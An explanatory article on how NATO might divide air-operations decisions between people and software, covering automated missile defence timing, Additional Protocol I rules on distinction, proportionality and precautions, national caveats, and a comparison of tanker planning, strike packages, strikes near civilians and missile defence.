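Verney and Vinçotte of Airbus would let software act alone in missile defence. A simple calculation supports this by showing that an officer may not have time to approve each launch separately. Suppose six missiles approach a base together at one kilometre a second, and radar detects them 90 km away. The defenders want to hit them at least 15 km from the base, and an interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach that distance, so they must launch within 50 seconds of detection. If tracking and identification take 15 seconds, 35 seconds remain, which is enough for only three approvals of ten seconds each. The officer could approve all six launches at once, but would then have no time to check each track.

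On 25 November 2026, Admiral Vandier told reporters in Brussels that NATO would certainly lose the war if it slowed everything down, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat. He was talking about developing the technology, so the remark does not show that he favours automatic fire.

War on the Rocks calls automated air defence the closest precedent for AI in targeting, because it can complete an engagement without human involvement. But it does so only under a narrow range of conditions that people set in advance. Those conditions don't protect people if the system misidentifies what it detects, as Patriot did in 2003. They can also become looser over time, as they did for Patriot's automatic mode.

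### What the law asks of a commander

The main written rules on targeting are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Every NATO member except the United States and Turkey has joined it, and its central rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions also bind those two as customary law. The EU's AI Act excludes military AI. The UN General Assembly has affirmed that existing law applies to AI-enabled military systems, but its resolutions are not binding.

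Distinction means that commanders may attack only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A building's use can change within a week, so a year-old record is weak evidence of its current use. If there is doubt about a place that normally serves civilians, such as a school, the protocol requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian. The protocol doesn't define doubt as a percentage, but a classifier's score of 70% leaves considerable doubt.

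Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the commander anticipates. Software can estimate blast and the number of people nearby, but no formula converts lives into military advantage. The estimate can also mislead if it is only an average. Suppose a program predicts an average of two civilian deaths at each of two sites. Two caretakers live at the first site. The second shelters 20 people one night in ten and is otherwise empty. A commander who sees only the averages won't know that checking the second site again could show whether people are there tonight.

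Precautions are the steps a commander must take before and during an attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. They must also give an effective warning if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit.

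If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the protocol also requires the attacker to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose an air force can stop trains by bombing either a station in a town or a bridge in open country. A tool that ranks targets only by military value might rank the station slightly higher, but the rule would favor the bridge. The United States does not accept this rule as customary law, so officers from different allied countries could draw different conclusions from the same list.

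These rules do not forbid a commander to rely on software, and commanders already rely on analysts they have never met. In 2003, in the case of Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. Applying this test to a machine recommendation would presumably mean considering how often the tool errs in such conditions, how old its data are and whether there was time for another check.

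Better software may even raise the standard for checking targets. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances. If a program can compare a target record with a recent image in one minute, a headquarters will find it difficult to argue that the check was impracticable. A court might also give little weight to a shortage of time that the headquarters caused by approving more targets than its staff could examine.

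The protocol also requires states to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. Lawyers disagree about whether this requirement covers software that recommends attacks but does not carry them out. If it doesn't, a target-ranking tool may enter service without the legal review that a new bomb would need.

### Rules of engagement and national caveats

Rules of engagement are orders about when military units may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, approves them for NATO operations. Each country may then add caveats, which can restrict the use of its forces as well as its data. One government may allow its aircraft to patrol but not to bomb, and another may forbid attacks on certain kinds of target. In NATO air campaigns, nations have placed officers in the operations centre who can withdraw their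 country's aircraft from a mission, a power known as the red card.

Planning software can include caveats as constraints, but somebody has to translate them from diplomatic language and keep them current. Meeuwissen notes that even the composition of the software will raise political and legal questions and involve national interests. Some governments may not want to enter an exact list of what they would refuse to do in an allied database. Pilgaard proposed that people check the final recommendation against the rules of engagement and special instructions. These checks work if the headquarters produces a few plans a day, but they become a bottleneck if software produces hundreds.

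### Four decisions compared

NATO has not published a division of work between people and machines for particular air decisions. The law, principles and advice suggest roughly the following division for four such decisions.

| Decision | Time available | What software can do | What people should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker planning | Hours, or minutes after a breakdown | Build and revise the plan | Set the fuel reserve and priorities, approve the plan |
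| Strike package | Usually hours | Propose and rank several packages | Choose one and accept its risks |
| Strike near civilians | Usually hours or days | Collect evidence, estimate harm, flag old or missing data | Judge whether the target is military and the harm proportionate |
| Defence against missiles | Seconds to minutes | Identify and rank threats, and fire if a commander has authorised it | Set the area, period and types of target, watch and stop the system |

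**Tanker planning** is the easiest to hand over, because it fits Meeuwissen's description of routine work better than the other three and staff can check the result with a fuel calculation. National permissions still complicate it. Engineers have to clear each pairing of tanker and receiving aircraft, and a government may forbid its tankers to support bombing. If a tanker breaks down, the headquarters could let the software move aircraft to another one without asking, as long as the fuel reserve stays intact and no mission is cancelled. A planner should decide anything beyond that, because cancelling a mission changes the commander's priorities.

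The software can rank the options for a strike package, but it must apply legal and national limits first. Most NATO members have joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, while the United States and several others have not. A country that has joined may fight alongside one that uses these weapons, but may not expressly request their use when it has exclusive control over the choice of munition. An officer from a country that has joined could break this rule by approving a top-ranked option that includes cluster munitions.

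A package that depends on many governments is also more likely to fall through. If each of four countries has a 95% chance of agreeing to take part, and they decide independently, the chance that all four agree is about 81%. With eight countries it falls to about 66%. The best plan on paper may therefore be a poor choice, and the software should show which permissions are still missing. The commander chooses, because the options carry different risks for the crews and no one else can accept those risks on the force's behalf.

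A strike near civilians calls for the most restraint. Software can gather images, find contradictions, estimate the effects of different weapons and suggest ways to reduce harm, such as using a smaller bomb or striking at a later hour. Its recommendation to attack should not count as further evidence that the target is military, because the recommendation comes from the same data the officers are supposed to check. The explainability principle is most valuable here if staff take it to require details they can check, such as when somebody last confirmed how the building is used.

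When the target is moving and the commander has only minutes, the law requires fewer checks because fewer are feasible. The commander still may not attack something without identifying it as a military target. If serious doubt remains, the commander has to wait or let the target go, however high the program ranks it.

In missile defence, a person may be unable to approve every shot in time, so most of the legal judgement has to come earlier. Before enabling automatic fire, the commander should know which civil and friendly aircraft could enter the area, what the system might mistake for a missile and where debris would fall. The authorisation should cover a specific area and period, and end when the threat ends. A supervisor needs a clear way to stop the system and must have practised using it. Under its governability principle, NATO requires that people can deactivate a system that behaves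 unexpectedly, but with 35 seconds to act they will not prevent every mistake.

NATO leaves the decision to shoot down a civil aircraft in peacetime to the government of the country concerned. An authorisation to fire at missiles does not cover a hijacked airliner, even one flying towards a city at the speed of a cruise missile. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law allowing the armed forces to shoot down such an aircraft with innocent people on board. Software that recommends interceptions across several countries therefore has to identify whose airspace the aircraft is in and pass the decision to that government.
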